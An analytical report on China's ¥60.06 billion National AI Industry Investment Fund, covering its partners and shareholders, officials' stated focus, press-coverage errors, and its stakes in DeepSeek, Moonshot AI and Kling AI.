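# China's National AI Industry Investment Fund: owners, stated focus, investments and scale

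## Who owns and runs the fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is a Chinese state fund that buys shares in artificial-intelligence companies. It was legally established on 17 January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) of capital and is based in Shanghai's Xuhui district. Almost all of the money comes from the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, another state fund, which finances the chip industry. The press calls it Big Fund III. Qi's report on the registration in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard lists the new fund's permitted business as equity investment, investment management and asset management. The new fund is a limited partnership, and most of what outsiders know about who controls it follows from that legal form.

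Funds of this type are called government guidance funds. A state body provides capital, and a professional manager uses it to buy stakes in companies. The state hopes to steer an industry and attract other investors. The chip funds are the best-known example. According to *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*, a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), the first chip fund raised about ¥138.7 billion and drew in more than ¥500 billion from local funds and private equity. The second raised ¥204.2 billion and drew in nearly ¥600 billion.

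In a limited partnership, the general partner chooses the companies to invest in, negotiates the terms, signs the contracts and has unlimited liability for the partnership's debts. The limited partners supply most of the money and stay out of management, and in return they can lose no more than they committed. A limited partner can therefore own nearly all of a fund but have little formal say in what it buys.

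The ¥60.06 billion is committed capital, the money the partners have promised. Paid-in capital is the part they have transferred, usually in instalments as the manager finds deals, and invested capital is what the fund has spent on shares. These amounts can differ widely for years. The China Internet Investment Fund, another state fund, dates from January 2017 and has a planned size of ¥100 billion. Nearly ten years later, its paid-in capital was ¥30.1 billion, according to a commentator's tally on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

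### The two partners

Big Fund III holds approximately 99.90% of the fund as its limited partner, and Guozhi Investment, a private equity manager, holds approximately 0.10% as its general partner. The best evidence on ownership is a stock-exchange filing of 31 August 2026, Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company listed in Hong Kong, agreed to let the fund buy about 1.14% of its video-generation business, Kling AI.

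On capital of ¥60.06 billion, those percentages mean Big Fund III has promised ¥60 billion and Guozhi Investment ¥60 million, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), a South China Morning Post report republished by The Star, described the fund as a joint venture of the two partners. That is formally accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean a roughly even split.

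Kuaishou also traced each partner one step up. The largest single shareholder of Big Fund III is China's Ministry of Finance. Guozhi Investment's ultimate controller is the Shanghai branch of the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, the city body that oversees municipal state companies. So the money is national and the manager is municipal. (Reports from early 2025 give the manager's name with "(Shanghai)" in the middle, and Kuaishou gives it without. A change of name is the likeliest explanation, since Qi too placed the manager under a Shanghai state-asset company.)

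On paper, a company under Shanghai's government decides how to spend ¥60 billion, 99.9% of which came from Big Fund III. How far this holds in practice depends on the partnership agreement, which the partners have not published. Large limited partners often negotiate for seats on a fund's investment committee, which votes on each purchase, or for a veto over certain deals. Big Fund III's share put it in a strong position to ask for both. Zhang Jianhua, the official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) who oversees the fund, said in April 2025 that it was set up under the guidance of MIIT and the Ministry of Finance, The Star reported. The ministries' role is also unclear, since "guidance" could mean anything from naming the sectors to clearing individual deals.

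The fund's manager belongs to Shanghai, which might affect how the fund invests. In April 2026 the city's state-asset regulator issued guidance on the private equity funds of the companies it supervises (上海市国资委, *关于进一步推动市国资委监管企业私募股权投资基金高质量发展的指导意见*, 2026). The guidance calls for clear boundaries between a fund's investors, its manager and its supervisor, which would help protect a national investor's money from local use. But it also asks the city and its districts to work more closely around each district's leading industries, and a manager owned by the city has some reason to favour local companies. The purchases so far show little sign of this. Kling AI belongs to a Beijing company, and in November 2026 the fund became a shareholder of Shiyuan Technology, a Shenzhen company, according to a notice on Sina (新浪网, *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技*, 2026). However, two deals are a small sample, and the manager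 could favour Shanghai in other ways, for instance by asking a company to open an office there.

Guozhi Investment probably has more to gain from managing the fund than from its own ¥60 million contribution. General partners normally earn a yearly fee on the capital they manage, plus a share of any profit. The rates for this fund are not public, but a fee of 1% of committed capital, for example, would bring in about ¥600 million a year, ten times the manager's contribution.

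### The shareholders behind Big Fund III

The fund has only two partners, so the other state investors participate indirectly, as shareholders of Big Fund III. That company was established on 24 May 2024 and has 19 shareholders and registered capital of ¥344 billion, slightly more than the first two chip funds combined. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) listed the eight largest stakes found in shareholder records, and The Standard compiled the contributions announced by the big state banks. The table combines these figures. The amounts for the ministry, China Development Bank Capital and Shanghai Guosheng are calculated from their percentage stakes, and the last column divides Big Fund III's ¥60 billion commitment to the AI fund among its shareholders in proportion to their stakes.

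| Shareholder of Big Fund III | Pledge (¥ billion) | Stake | Proportional part of the AI fund's ¥60 billion (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 60.0 | 17.44% | 10.5 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 36.0 | 10.47% | 6.3 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 30.0 | 8.72% | 5.2 |
| ICBC, Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China (21.5 each) | 86.0 | 25.00% | 15.0 |
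| Bank of Communications | 20.0 | 5.81% | 3.5 |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 8.0 | 2.33% | 1.4 |
| Ten other shareholders | 104.0 | 30.23% | 18.1 |
| Total | 344.0 | 100% | 60.0 |

The ministry is the largest shareholder, with just over a sixth of the company. The six banks together pledged nearly twice as much, ¥114 billion or 33.14%, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). Much of what looks like government spending on AI is therefore bank capital, and state banks will bear a good part of the loss if the investments fail.

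The ministry pledged ¥60 billion to Big Fund III, which happens to have pledged the same amount to the AI fund, but the ministry's proportional part of that second pledge is only about ¥10.5 billion. Shanghai Guosheng is an investment company of the Shanghai government, so the city provides some of the fund's money as well as its manager. At most about nine-tenths of the capital is national, and perhaps less, depending on who the ten smaller shareholders are.

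The banks' announcements are also the best guide to when the money will arrive. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) said in its *Announcement on External Investment* of 27 May 2024 that it would invest ¥21.5 billion of its own capital and expected to pay in full within ten years of Big Fund III's registration, or by May 2034. Postal Savings Bank gave the same ten-year period for its ¥8 billion in a notice to the Shanghai exchange, *中国邮政储蓄银行股份有限公司关于对外投资的公告* (2024). Both banks added that the timetable still needed the authorities' consent because a revised Company Law was due to take effect on 1 July 2024.

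The AI fund's ¥60 billion is therefore pledged by a company whose own capital is largely pledged rather than paid in. This isn't improper, since investment funds generally call for money when they need it and banks have no reason to leave billions idle in a fund's account. But the ¥60 billion is the most the fund can spend from its present commitments over many years, and it is almost no guide to how much cash the fund has now.

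### Why the ¥60 billion is not extra money

The AI fund's ¥60 billion from Big Fund III is about 17% of that fund's ¥344 billion. The only new money in the AI fund is Guozhi Investment's ¥60 million, so the two funds together total ¥344.06 billion. Adding their sizes gives ¥404.06 billion, which counts the ¥60 billion twice. Adding the six banks' pledges, which are also already included in the ¥344 billion, raises the mistaken total to ¥518.06 billion.

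If Big Fund III transferred the full ¥60 billion to the AI fund, it would have ¥284 billion left for everything else, including at least two other investment vehicles. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), drawing on the Chinese chip-news site ijiwei, names Huaxin Dingxin and Guotou Jixin. Huaxin Dingxin invests in advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and in chip designs for licensing, while Guotou Jixin invests in chipmaking equipment and materials. Guotou Jixin has been more active, and its larger deals include a ¥450 million investment in the equipment maker Tuojing Jianke. Huaxin Dingxin had disclosed only two investments by August 2026, including ¥300 million for 31.58% of the chip-design company Tiansui Xinyuan.

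TrendForce also described a Big Fund III arm for AI computing chips but did not name it. That arm's holdings include Beijing Aijie Kexin, which designs AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. The AI fund became a shareholder in the same company in July 2026, according to the newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) in *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026). The unnamed arm is therefore very likely the AI fund itself. If so, it would be wrong to label the ¥344 billion "chips" and the ¥60 billion "AI", even after removing the overlap, because some of the AI money goes into chips.

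Nesting of this kind is common in Chinese state finance. In December 2025, three regional venture capital guidance funds, each worth more than ¥50 billion, completed registration as parts of a three-tier national structure, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Adding up the tiers of such a structure counts the same money twice wherever an upper tier finances a lower one. Claims about money "drawn in" can also double-count. The ¥500 billion that 环球网 credited to the first chip fund includes local funds, so a city's fund is counted twice if the city also includes it in its own total.

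Beijing announced a ¥100 billion fund for AI and robotics in February 2025, and Shenzhen planned one of ¥10 billion, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*. Neither appears to be part of Big Fund III, so both add to the total of state money. The very large totals come from counting both the money that ministries, banks and cities pledge and the shares that funds buy with it, so it is safest to count only one of the two.

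### What the partners have not disclosed

The fund's 13-year term runs to early 2038. The amount paid in is not public. zhangxinyue wrote in April 2025 that Big Fund III had "injected" the full ¥60 billion, but that wording is weak evidence of a transfer. A reporter could mistake a registered commitment for a payment, and it would be odd for Big Fund III to hand over the whole sum within three months when its own shareholders had ten years to pay.

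The October 2026 tally on 新浪网 used company registers and press reports to trace roughly ¥5.4 billion of the fund's spending, or 9% of its capital, across about 16 deals. Officials had published no list of investments to check it against. The true figure may well be higher, because a register shows new shareholders and changes in registered capital, but usually not what the shareholders paid. For example, Aijie Kexin's registered capital rose from about ¥5.28 million to ¥5.41 million, but the price paid cannot be worked out from that change.

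The fund's partners and capital seem unchanged since Kuaishou's filing. The same tally still listed ¥60.06 billion and Big Fund III as the sole limited partner on 22 October, and the notice about Shiyuan Technology on 18 November used the fund's existing name. The partners have not disclosed the manager's fees or the investment committee's members. Without knowing the committee's members and voting rules, an outsider cannot tell whether Guozhi Investment can approve a purchase that Big Fund III opposes.

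## What officials said it would buy, and how it was reported

Officials did not announce the fund when the partners registered it in January 2025. Reporters learned of it through Qichacha, a commercial service that resells data from China's company register. On 20 January, Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported the partners' names, the capital and the business scope from the register entry. The scope was so generic that almost any Chinese investment fund could register it, and only the fund's name pointed to AI.

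Lacking specific details, the press published general remarks. Global Times quoted the economist Liu Gang, who called the fund vital to the AI industry. *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间* (环球网, 2025) included a research institute's comments on AI in factories and a broker's on AI in personal computers. The business site Verdict reported that the register gave no specific details.

Yicai's *The third phase of the big fund was officially established* (2025) reported a forecast by the brokerage Huaxin Securities that Big Fund III would probably favour high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to an AI processor, so that data reaches it quickly. The forecast was reasonable, but it is poor evidence of what the AI fund would buy. It was about the parent fund, which buys into chip companies anyway, and it appeared in a text promoting an exchange-traded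 fund of AI shares.

### Zhang Jianhua's description in April 2025

The first official description came three months later, when Zhang Jianhua, whom zhangxinyue identified as deputy director of MIIT's planning department, spoke at a conference in Shenzhen. Zhang said the fund would invest throughout the AI supply chain, including in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, according to the South China Morning Post, which cited the state-run Shanghai Securities News. Those categories cover chips and data centres, AI models, training data and the products built on the models, so they probably include almost every AI company.

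Zhang was more specific about the stage of investment, saying the fund would "invest early, invest small, and invest in cutting-edge areas", in zhangxinyue's translation. A fund this large would struggle to make only small, early investments. At ¥50 million per stake, for example, ¥60 billion would pay for 1,200 stakes, and the manager would have to examine and then oversee every company. In the published accounts, Zhang set no limit on a company's age or value and reserved no money for young companies, so the fund's later investments in large model developers do not strictly contradict his statement.

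He also called the fund "national-level patient capital". Patient capital is the Chinese government's term for long-term, risk-tolerant investment. A fund that must repay its investors soon has to prefer companies close to a sale or a stock-market listing, and a robotics start-up may need a decade to reach either. The fund's 13-year term allows somewhat more time than the ten years or so that are usual in venture capital. But the term applies to the whole fund rather than to each investment, so the manager would have only about five years to sell a stake bought in early 2033. The label has also spread to other funds. Cao (2026) reported in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* on a ¥3.91 billion "patient capital" fund formed by Chinese chip companies.

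Zhang singled out only one field, embodied AI, meaning AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, usually through robots. He called it an "effective path for the commercialisation of AI" and said the fund would watch for technical breakthroughs and match its investments to the sector's commercial progress and need for finance. The choice followed national policy, since the central government's annual work report had mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time that year, zhangxinyue noted. It also suited the audience, since Shenzhen is a centre of hardware manufacturing.

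A general shortage of capital is no longer a good reason for state investment in embodied AI. Chinese companies in the field raised ¥93.5 billion in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). That is more than the fund can spend in 13 years. The 322 deals averaged about ¥290 million. State money could still help a robot maker that private investors consider too risky.

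### Later statements by the ministry

On 18 April 2025, about a week after the reports of Zhang's speech, MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, presented the fund at a news conference. Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that MIIT and the Ministry of Finance had jointly established it to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technologies. Their article mentions neither early-stage companies nor the supply chain. "Infrastructure" suggests data centres and chips, which fit Zhang's "computing power" but hardly "invest small". Xie may have chosen a different emphasis from Zhang, or the reporters may have shortened a longer answer. Xie listed the fund alongside other achievements, such as 11 national AI pilot zones and more than 40 specialised small companies that the state had recognised as "little giants".

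Officials then said little about the fund in public until the second half of 2026. On 26 August, MIIT's vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry would encourage AI funds to gather financial "活水" ("flowing water", or fresh money) and to invest more, according to 新华网 in *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水”* (2026). Xin did not name any fund. His remark plausibly covers this one, but it is not evidence of a new contribution to it.

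The most recent statement is from 19 October 2026, when Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, answered a reporter's question at a State Council news conference on using technology to develop commerce. 田 (2026), in *工信部：2025年我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, reported the full answer on the news site Guangming Online (光明网). Wei listed five areas of progress and mentioned the fund in the fifth, between an open-source software community and new rules on ethics reviews. Wei said that the state had set up the ¥60 billion fund and that it had "投出一批优质项目" (invested in a batch of high-quality projects).

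That clause is the entire official progress report. 新浪网 pointed out that Wei named no companies and gave no sums. Wei left out early-stage companies, one of the two priorities from April 2025. The other, embodied AI, came up only later in the answer, among the technologies that the ministry plans to promote, and Wei did not link it to the fund. Wei also did not explain what made the projects "high-quality". In the published accounts, none of these officials has given a target for the number of investments, their pace or their division among chips, models and robots. The stated focus is therefore too vague for outsiders to hold the fund to it.

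News outlets reported the clause differently. 新京报, in *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元* (2026), reported only that the fund existed and left out its investments. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目* (2026) put the investments in its headline and added details of the three that had been disclosed. The details are useful, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that Wei had named the companies.

### The State Council's guidance on government funds

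Ten days before the partners registered the fund, the General Office of the State Council (2025), the administrative office of China's cabinet, published guidance on how government investment funds should work. The guidance mostly sets out remedies, but the introduction to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the problems behind it: local governments use funds to poach companies and talent from their neighbours, fund managers are incompetent or too cautious, and officials micromanage investment decisions.

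To curb poaching, the guidance bars governments from setting up funds to attract investment to their area. It also encourages them to reduce or drop local investment quotas, which oblige a fund to put a set amount into companies in the place that financed it. This part isn't binding, and a city that pays into a fund has an obvious reason to want a quota. In his Shenzhen speech, Zhang promised more support for the city's companies and said the fund was willing to work with Shenzhen to increase their "capital, confidence and capacity". The guidance does encourage national funds to cooperate with local ones, but if officials make similar promises in every city they visit, the fund's manager will face many local claims on the same money.

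The main remedy for managers' caution is protection from blame. Without it, investing early is risky for a state manager, because most early-stage companies fail. A manager may be investigated for losing public money on a failed start-up but usually faces no consequences for missing a good investment. The guidance calls for tolerance of normal investment risk and for evaluators not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It also encourages governments to exempt managers from liability if they did their checks properly and followed the rules.

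Under the rule on fees, new government funds should generally base management fees on paid-in capital or on the amount invested. If the fund follows that rule and charges 1% of the amount invested, Guozhi Investment would earn about ¥54 million a year on the roughly ¥5.4 billion of spending that 新浪网 traced, compared with ¥600 million if the fee were based on the full commitment. A manager paid this way earns more by investing faster. The rule therefore also discourages leaving money idle, though it could encourage a few very large purchases, which take less work per yuan than many small ones.

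The guidance forbids government departments to use administrative means to interfere with a fund's daily management or specific investment decisions. They may still monitor the direction of investment, track progress and appoint observers. Under these rules, MIIT could tell the manager to look at robotics, but not to buy a particular robot maker. Compliance is hard to check from outside, because an official can make a preference known without issuing an order. Funds must report regularly to their investors and to the ministries in charge of the industry, but the guidance does not require them to publish their holdings. Wei gave no names or sums, which was consistent with the guidance.

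It is also unclear which of the guidance's categories suits the AI fund. The guidance divides government funds into venture capital funds, which back small and early-stage technology companies, and industry funds, which strengthen key parts of production chains. The AI fund's name and Zhang's supply-chain list both fit an industry fund. But "invest early, invest small" is close to the guidance's wording for venture funds, which may run longer, take a larger share of government money and be evaluated later. Because both descriptions are used, the fund can claim the longer timelines allowed to a venture fund and still make the large purchases of an industry fund.

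### Errors in the coverage

Only the official description of the fund was new in April 2025, but reports commonly presented the fund itself as new. Benzinga's *China's $8.2 Billion Fund Targets AI Startups* (2025) opened by saying that China "has announced" the fund. Ma and Tan's headline said China was setting it up, and their article gave no founding date. A careless researcher adding up Chinese state spending could therefore count the same ¥60 billion fund twice, once for January and once for April.

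Wrong dates also led to wrong explanations of why the fund was created. Benzinga's Japanese edition said it was launched soon after new US tariffs, though the same article dated it to January. The partners registered the fund three days before Donald Trump took office, so it cannot have been a response to his tariffs. More commonly, outlets including the South China Morning Post linked it to US chip export controls tightened only days before its registration. That explanation fits the dates, but officials could hardly have designed a ¥60 billion fund and secured the approvals in a few days. Earlier export controls may well have been among the reasons for creating it.

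Reporters also blurred the difference between money promised and money paid. For example, zhangxinyue's article used the word "injected". Verdict called the ¥60 billion "initial capital", which could suggest both that the cash had arrived and that more would follow. The South China Morning Post correctly called Big Fund III's ¥344 billion "registered capital", the amount shareholders have committed to contribute. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese company records distinguish subscribed contributions (认缴) from paid-in ones (实缴), but 环球网 used 出资额, which means "amount contributed" and can refer to either.

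The largest numerical error is in McKay's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy*, which gives Big Fund III's registered capital as 47.5 billion yuan. The correct figure is ¥344 billion, or about $47.5 billion at the rate of 7.25 yuan to the dollar that zhangxinyue used. McKay evidently kept the dollar amount and changed the currency, understating Big Fund III's capital about sevenfold. Big Fund III promised about 17% of its capital to the AI fund, but by McKay's figure it would have promised more than all of it.

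### Why "$8.2 billion" became "$9 billion"

In early 2025 most English-language reports valued the fund at $8.2 billion. In October 2026 Caixin, 财新网's publisher, headlined its English version "China Steps Up AI Investment With $9 Billion Fund Backing Model Developers". The dollar figure was higher because the yuan had risen against the dollar. No partner had added to the fund's ¥60.06 billion in between.

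The table shows the effect. For Global Times, Yicai, and Yicai's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026), the exchange rate is a yuan amount in the article divided by its dollar equivalent.

| Date | Source of the rate | Yuan per dollar | Value of ¥60.06 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Global Times | 7.32 | $8.21 billion |
| April 2025 | zhangxinyue | 7.25 | $8.28 billion |
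| July 2026 | Yicai | 6.78 | $8.86 billion |
| August 2026 | Kuaishou's filing | 6.81 | $8.82 billion |
| September 2026 | Yicai | 6.71 | $8.95 billion |

At the exchange rate in Kuaishou's filing, the fund is worth about $8.8 billion. The exchange rate therefore accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of the apparent $0.8 billion growth between the two headline figures, and rounding accounts for the rest. "$9 billion" is a fair rounding at the September rate. "Steps up" is a fair description of the fund's spending, since the fund had bought stakes in several companies by then, but it is harder to defend as a description of the fund's size. The yuan figure is safer for comparisons over time because the partners made their commitments in yuan.

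## What the fund has bought: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Kling AI

财新网 listed three direct investments as disclosed in October 2026, in DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Kling AI. All three develop large AI models. Most of the evidence on prices comes from the company register and from required stock exchange filings by listed companies that were involved.

Investors usually express the price of a stake as a post-money valuation, which is the company's value just after a funding round, including the new money. If someone pays ¥1 million for 1% of a company, its post-money valuation is ¥100 million. Investors extrapolate this figure from the price of the shares sold in that round, not from an offer to buy the whole company.

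### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for its low-cost models, took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than ¥50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Some had speculated that the national chip fund would lead the round. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about ¥20 billion himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

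One of Jiang's sources put the post-money valuation at about ¥400 billion. Better evidence came a month later from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had money in one of the investing funds. Korrun told shareholders the fund had paid ¥2.9 billion for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of ¥350.88 billion, Reuters reported. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) estimated ¥320–350 billion from the disclosures of Korrun and another listed company.

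The AI fund appeared in the register in July with about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). At Korrun's price, that stake would cost about ¥980 million, the same sum that 财新网 gave. A reporter could have calculated that sum by multiplying the stake by the valuation, so the match is weak confirmation. But a separate report, discussed below, put the fund's payment at ¥1 billion, so the amount is probably about right. It was roughly 2% of the whole round, or 3% of the money that didn't come from Liang.

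The other outside investors bought their shares through a partnership that holds 8.52% of DeepSeek. The internet company Tencent owns a third of that partnership, the battery maker CATL about 12%, and NetEase and JD.com about 10% each. These investors had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The AI fund was exempt from all these conditions, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarised reporting by the US technology site The Information. Techmeme's *Sources*, summarising a Bloomberg story, also reported that the fund gained voting rights while Tencent and JD.com got none. The register is consistent with both accounts because it lists the fund as a direct shareholder, outside the partnership.

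The fund's 0.28% stake gives it little voting power, so its right to information is probably worth more to it. Under Chinese company law, a direct shareholder in a limited liability company like DeepSeek can read its financial reports and ask to inspect its accounting books, while a partner in Liang's vehicle depends on what the vehicle's manager passes on. The fund was also the only outside investor in that round exempt from the lock-up and therefore free to sell early, which is hard to reconcile with officials' description of it as "patient capital".

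#### The second round

DeepSeek raised another ¥105.5 billion in October 2026. Its original target was ¥50 billion, but it doubled this during the round, partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from about ¥15 million to ¥19 million in four months. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described a round with many technology companies and state institutions taking part. According to 智东西's summary, the AI fund put in ¥1 billion, the same amount as in June.

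*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that the AI fund is not among the 31 new partners registered in the vehicle for the second round. The fund would not appear there if it had again bought shares directly, and the amounts suggest that it did. Tencent reportedly paid ¥10 billion for 9.5653% of the vehicle, which implies that the vehicle's investors paid about ¥104.5 billion in total. That leaves ¥1 billion of the round unaccounted for, the same amount attributed to the fund.

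DeepSeek's valuation after the round is slightly uncertain. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put it at about ¥615.5 billion. But DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, so the new shares make up about 17.4% of the enlarged company. If investors paid ¥105.5 billion for them, the whole company was worth about ¥605 billion.

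At that lower figure, the second ¥1 billion bought the fund about 0.17% of DeepSeek. The new shares diluted its first stake from 0.28% to about 0.23%, leaving it with about 0.4% in total. The price per share had risen by a little over 40% since June, so the shares the fund had bought for roughly ¥2 billion were worth about ¥2.4 billion on paper.

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities each took 7.65% of the vehicle, or about ¥8 billion, and a company 99% owned by Liang manages it. The size of the AI fund's investment therefore does not explain its apparent direct holding. Not every state body could get a direct holding. Yang was told of a state investor that stayed out because its rules barred it from such structures. Others who asked for better terms through their fund managers were mostly told there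 was no room to negotiate.

### Moonshot AI

Much less is public about Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. 财新网 reported that the AI fund joined its F round, a late-stage fundraising, which valued the company at $35 billion post-money. It did not report how much the fund paid or what stake it received, and the fund's terms are not public. Jiang had put Moonshot AI's valuation at $30 billion in mid-June, so the F round probably closed later. At the September 2026 exchange rate, $35 billion is about ¥235 billion, so an investment of ¥1 billion, for example, would buy a little over 0.4% of the company.

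On 9 July, 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported that a technology fund linked to the national social security fund had become a shareholder in Moonshot AI, along with a Shenzhen fund and others it did not name. The AI fund may have been among the others or may have come in later. Moonshot AI's registered capital rose from ¥1 million to about ¥1.524 million in the same registration change, which would mean that the new shares made up about a third of the company. That is a lot for one late round, so the company may have been registering investors from several rounds at once, and the change can't reliably be used to work out a price.

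### Kling AI

Kling AI is the best-documented purchase because of Kuaishou's filings. Kuaishou is moving the business into a subsidiary, Beijing Kling, and selling part of it to outsiders. Under the terms in Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), filed on 2 July, investors could put in up to $3 billion (¥20.45 billion) for about 16.67% of the company. Kuaishou valued the business at $15 billion before the new money, so it was worth $18 billion afterwards. The AI fund's purchase of 1.14% for ¥1.4 billion implies the same valuation, about ¥123 billion ($18 billion).

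This was a high price for a business with revenue of about ¥1.1 billion in 2025, but Kling was growing fast. By March 2026 its monthly revenue was equivalent to about $500 million a year, and the investors were paying about 36 times that.

The fund joined Kling's round on 31 August, the last day of a 60-day window for investors that opened on 2 July. It took exactly the ¥1.4 billion that the agreements signed in July had left unsold. There was room for another late investor, Charoen Pokphand Robot, only because some earlier investors cut their contributions by more than others raised theirs. Kling most likely reserved the ¥1.4 billion while the fund got its approvals, although the fund may simply have taken what was left.

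The fund contributed just under 7% of the round. The only larger single contribution was ¥1.69 billion from a Shanghai partnership. Alibaba's cloud business put in ¥1.36 billion, two Tencent companies together put in the same amount, and Baidu put in ¥341 million. The China Internet Investment Fund, a Beijing municipal AI fund, a Chongqing manufacturing fund and an investment company registered in Abu Dhabi also took part.

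#### Votes

The fund has 1.14% of Kling's equity but 0.90% of the votes, assuming Kling issues all the shares it has set aside for staff. Its share of the votes is smaller because Gai Kun, a Kling employee, has 3% of the equity but 23.62% of the votes. Those percentages are consistent with Gai's shares carrying ten votes each and all others carrying one. Kuaishou keeps 68.33% of the equity and nearly 54% of the votes, so it can win an ordinary vote on its own.

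The investors have a right of consent over certain important matters, but only if those who supplied more than half of the money agree. The fund would need the support of other investors who supplied a further 43% of the round.

#### What triggers a buy-back

Every investor in the round also received a redemption right, which lets it make Kling buy back the investor's shares if Kling misses either of two deadlines. Kling must complete its stock-market listing by 30 October 2031, or by an earlier deadline in the agreement. The deadline for the reorganisation is nine months after the last date for payment. By then, Kling's companies must acquire the overseas part of the business and, as far as the law requires, obtain a telecommunications licence and file their AI models or algorithms with the authorities. An investor has 12 months after a missed deadline to ask for its money.

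The one concession to Kling is that investors must wait to exercise their right if the company has already applied to list when the deadline arrives. They regain the right if the listing is still incomplete 12 months after the application, or if Kling withdraws the application, the authorities reject it, or it lapses.

The buy-back price is the original investment plus 8% a year in simple interest, adjusted for dividends. If the fund paid its ¥1.4 billion at the end of October 2026 and Kling had still not listed five years later, the fund could demand ¥1.96 billion, a compound return of about 7% a year. If Kling does list, the fund keeps its shares and any gain in their value, so on paper the investment is close to a loan with a chance of a much larger profit.

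The protection has two large gaps. It covers a failure to list, but if Kling lists at a poor price, the fund bears the loss. It also depends on Kling being able to pay, and if Kling fails to list because its business is weak, it will probably also struggle to find the cash. If every investor asked for its money after five years, Kling would owe about ¥28.6 billion, more than eight times its annual revenue at the March 2026 rate. Kling's group companies share liability for the payment, but the terms Kuaishou set out include no guarantee from Kuaishou itself.

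The ¥1.4 billion is also a signed commitment rather than a confirmed payment. Investors pay after Kling has met several conditions, and the deadline for meeting them is the end of December 2026.

### How much of the fund is invested

The table sets the purchases side by side. The figures for the second DeepSeek round rest partly on the calculations above.

| Purchase | Date | Amount | Stake | Post-money valuation | Known terms |
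|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, first round | June 2026 | About ¥0.98 billion | 0.28% | About ¥351 billion | Direct shares with votes, no five-year lock-up |
| DeepSeek, second round | October 2026 | About ¥1 billion | About 0.17% | ¥605–616 billion | Probably direct shares |
| Moonshot AI, F round | By October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $35 billion (about ¥235 billion) | None |
| Kling AI | August 2026 | ¥1.4 billion | 1.14% (0.90% of votes) | About ¥123 billion | Right to sell back at cost plus 8% a year |

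The two amounts that can be worked out from 财新网's list total ¥2.38 billion, or about 4% of the fund's ¥60.06 billion. The second DeepSeek purchase raises this to ¥3.38 billion, or 5.6%. 新浪网 published its wider tally of about ¥5.4 billion before the details of that purchase came out. If the tally left the purchase out, adding it would bring the total to about ¥6.4 billion, under 11% of the fund.

Caixin's list left out the fund's July purchase of shares in the chip designer Aijie Kexin. Caixin probably uses "disclosed" to mean deals that the press or a stock-exchange filing had described in some detail. When the fund bought into Shiyuan Technology in November, the company's registered capital grew from about ¥6.57 million to ¥7.77 million, according to Sina. The fund and the other new investors, including a Changzhou venture fund, may therefore together hold around 15%.

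The evidence that the fund invested in the robot maker Deep Robotics is weaker. Fundable, an investor database, lists the company as the fund's only investment and describes the fund as the lead investor. Fundable is a poor guide to the fund's holdings because it omits DeepSeek and Kling, but it could still be right about Deep Robotics. Confirming the investment would matter because none of the fund's three large purchases is in embodied AI, Zhang Jianhua's stated priority.

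The fund may also invest through other funds. 财新网 called the three purchases "direct" investments, which doesn't rule out indirect ones, but there is no good evidence of any so far. Companies it backed indirectly would be hard to trace, because the register would show the smaller fund as their shareholder.

### Large companies and the promise to invest small

Zhang had said that the fund would invest early and invest small. Its stakes are small, but even the least valuable of the three companies was worth about ¥123 billion. The investments in DeepSeek and Kling were early in the sense that both were taking outside money for the first time, though both already had well-known products.

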